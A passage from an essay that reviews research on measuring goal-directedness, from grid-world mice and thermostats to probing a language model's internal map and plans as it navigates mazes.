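| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
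| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 92.1 with a fixed goal, 30.3 if the goal can change |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct path favours the goal-seeker by over 900 to 1. Even the clumsy path to a balloon favours it, because a table of reactions is unlikely to produce a long route through a maze. The fifth path looks mechanical if the observer assumes one fixed goal, but purposeful if he allows the goal to change.

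For the random path, the device hypothesis gets a probability of 92%, but only because the comparison has no third option. Choosing among four directions at random would score 138.6, which is better than both hypotheses. MacDermott and colleagues' measure, by contrast, would be close to zero for this path.

The result for the second path depends on which goals are on the list. Orseau and colleagues note that the triangle might seem to want to avoid walls, but this wasn't one of the four candidate goals. If it had been, the goal-seeking hypothesis would have done better.

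The comparison with a device can't help in cases like the mouse, where "go where the cheese is" predicts the behaviour equally well as a reflex and as a goal. Orseau and colleagues discuss Dennett's similar example of a thermostat, which we can describe just as simply either way. The comparison is more informative when a short statement of the goal accounts for many different moves, as in their example of the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without searching ahead. That part only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its millions of numerical weights.

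### Cheese that isn't there

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their first example is a mouse in a grid without cheese. Nothing the mouse does can get it cheese, so every policy is equally good and wandering about is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. They conclude that the measure is too permissive, because any agent would count as pursuing whatever it can't influence.

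MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that an agent scores zero for any utility function it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in this grid, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This reply isn't convincing, because the score is an amount of evidence, not a percentage of the maximum, and a zero means the behaviour gives us no reason to ascribe the goal. The same applies to their cheese-craving stone, which can't move, and to a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes.

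A better version of the objection is that the score can be too low. A hungry mouse that searches every corner of an empty grid seems to want cheese, but it scores zero for the goal of getting cheese. This is Scheffler's problem again. The search would be good evidence of the goal if the observer replaced his causal model with the mouse's own, in which there may be cheese around the next corner, but to do that he would need to know what the mouse believes.

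He could also put cheese in the grid and watch. Kenton and colleagues used this kind of test in *Discovering Agents* (2023) to define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock may happen to be the right size to reduce the flow of water through a pipe, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

However, the result depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. If someone changes a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will carry on as before, so it is not an agent on its own. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so *Discovering Agents* counts the thermostat and the process that created it as a single agent. The goal we find may then belong mostly to the designers, as Taylor might have expected.

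### This cheese or any cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard also ask what exactly the mouse wants. It may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese only if it comes with olives, or just to stop being hungry. For every goal we propose, the same behaviour also fits a more specific one.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a test that can sometimes separate such goals. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that action just as good for the agent. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He wouldn't light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

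Suppose the cheese always lies on a yellow square. A mouse that always goes there scores 0.69 for both cheese and yellow squares. If the observer paints both ends of the grid yellow and the mouse still goes to the cheese, reaching yellow squares was a side effect of pursuing the cheese. If the observer instead puts cheese at both ends and paints only one yellow, a mouse whose goal is cheese should show no preference between them.

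This test is less useful for separating ends from means. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, a robot fetches coffee, and they count acquiring the beans as intended too. MacDermott and colleagues prove that when an agent can affect one thing only through another, its score for the second is at least as high as its score for the first. If the mouse eats cheese only to stop being hungry, it will score at least as high for cheese as for being full.

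Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no experiment gives a complete description of the goal, because there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested. But the same is true of most things we describe. An observer deciding where to put a mousetrap needs to know whether the mouse will come for cheddar, and can find that out without knowing whether it would also come for olives.

The score also depends on how finely the observer describes the actions. If the mouse can go in four directions and always picks the one with the cheese, it scores ln 4 = 1.39, compared with 0.69 for two directions. This makes sense if the score measures evidence, because the mouse is less likely to pick correctly by chance from four options than from two. But we can only use the scores to compare how goal-directed two animals are if we describe their options in the same way.

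### Two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard's third difficulty arises when several agents interact. They put two mice in the grid. Each smells the cheese and observes the other's decision, although both decide at the same time. The decisions therefore influence each other, creating a loop, which MacDermott and colleagues' causal models don't allow. If the mice compete, one may walk away from the cheese to mislead the other, so each has to reason about the other's reasoning. Game theorists have methods for such problems, but the work they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

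The loop comes partly from how the situation is described, because neither mouse can observe a decision the other is still making. If they take turns, there is no loop. An observer interested in only one mouse can also treat the other's policy as part of the environment, like the wind in the cliff experiment. He can then check, without solving the whole game, whether wanting cheese predicts what the first mouse does.

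This works as long as the second mouse keeps to its policy. If it adapts to the first, a goal that predicted the first mouse well last week may predict it badly today. MacDermott and colleagues accept a more general version of this problem, since their score applies only to the circumstances in which they measured it. The problem is serious for anyone who wants to forecast the behaviour of people or AI systems that learn from each other. But it concerns how difficult the measurement is and how widely it applies, and Rajcic and Søgaard agree that failing to measure something is no evidence that it isn't there.

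### What a good fit means

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from these cases that a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system, not an objective property of the system itself.

The score depends on the observer's choice of variables, utility functions and planner, but once these are fixed, the agent's behaviour determines the score. Similarly, a passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or the ground, but the observer doesn't decide the result of either measurement. A mouse that always turns left cannot score above zero for the goal of reaching cheese, whoever the observer is.

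On Dennett's view of goals, there is nothing more to find than a goal that fits the agent's behaviour well. This conclusion is an objection to anyone who takes the highest-scoring utility function to be the one cause of that behaviour, but hardly to MacDermott and colleagues, who start from Dennett's view. The cliff experiment shows why, since the goal that scored highest there was too narrow.

Rajcic and Søgaard don't reject such measures altogether, but they want researchers to state their modelling assumptions prominently. They also propose studying agents in realistic simulations to observe features such as persistence without first defining a goal. Simulations would provide more varied evidence, but to tell a persistent search from aimless wandering, we still have to say what the agent might be looking for.

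### Looking inside the agent

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that an observer can read an agent's goal directly from its brain or code when its behaviour fits too many goals to identify one. Two systems can pursue the same goal through completely different mechanisms, and part of the goal may lie outside the agent. For example, a mouse may learn to find cheese while representing only something yellow.

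To support their case, they trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks on one of two classification tasks, then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task the network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is only weak evidence that goals leave no trace inside an agent, because sorting data points is a very minimal kind of goal and a classifier may miss information that is present in the raw weights.

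*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) was an early attempt to detect goal-directedness from a system's internals. It defines a policy's goal-directedness as the probability of getting that policy by drawing a reward function at random and then choosing a nearly optimal policy for it, divided by the probability of getting it by drawing a policy at random. A classifier can estimate this ratio. If it is trained on equal numbers of both kinds of policy and gives a policy a probability of 0.8 of coming from a reward function, the estimated ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

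The first test used 10,000 small artificial environments with ten states each. The most useful clue was whether the policy ever stayed in the same state for good, which the optimal policies did less often. The second test used LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. Some copies were trained on mathematics problems with feedback on every token, or piece of text, and others with feedback on only one random token per sequence. Sparse feedback stood in for a goal that requires planning ahead. A classifier that examined the models' internal activations could tell the two kinds apart, even after training on a different set of problems. It also placed models with feedback on ten tokens between the two.

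The activations contain traces of how Xu and Rivera trained the models. These traces are evidence of goal-directedness only if sparse feedback produces it, as Xu and Rivera assume, and they call their results preliminary. The classifier also doesn't identify which goal a model has.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined both kinds of evidence in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, to move to a goal square in a grid. The grids ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and in layout from no inner walls to a full maze. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time.

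The model made fewer optimal moves in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model fetched the key and reached the goal every time a locked door blocked the way. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal, it took the one with a useless key 67.3% of the time.

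The model might have a weak desire for keys, judging by its behaviour alone. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it may instead associate keys with progress in games. It would be hard to tell these explanations apart without first proposing a desire for keys and working out what else that desire would lead the model to do.

They then trained small neural networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The best probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but located walls less precisely.

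This reconstructed map is a rough guide to what the model believes. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal according to the map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% were right on the map, so Arghal and colleagues attribute many of the mistakes to false beliefs rather than a lack of interest in the goal. An observer of Sam and the wasabi would want similar separate evidence about Sam's beliefs.

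But the map predicted the moves slightly less well than the real grid, where 86.9% of them were optimal. An inaccurate map would also make some mistakes look optimal by chance, because in an open grid two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. Arghal and colleagues got better results by allowing for several possible positions of the agent and the goal, but this also gives any move more chances to count as optimal.

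Other probes were used to predict the model's next moves. From activations recorded after the model had reasoned about the problem, the best probe predicted the first move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. From activations recorded before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. So the model seems to have some sort of plan, though the probes recover little of it beyond the first few steps.

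The researchers still had to propose a goal. They told the model where to go, trained the probe to find the square they had labelled as the goal, and judged the model's moves by whether they led there. They could not train a probe this way to find goals that nobody has thought of, because they would have no labels for it to learn from.

It is also unclear whether the model uses the information that the probes found. Arghal and colleagues replaced its activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them in a single layer, at the token positions where the probes worked, had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they replaced all layers at once, and only at the text describing the grid or just before the model's answer. The evidence that the model's internal map guides its behaviour would be much stronger if moving the goal on that map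 reliably sent the model to the new square.
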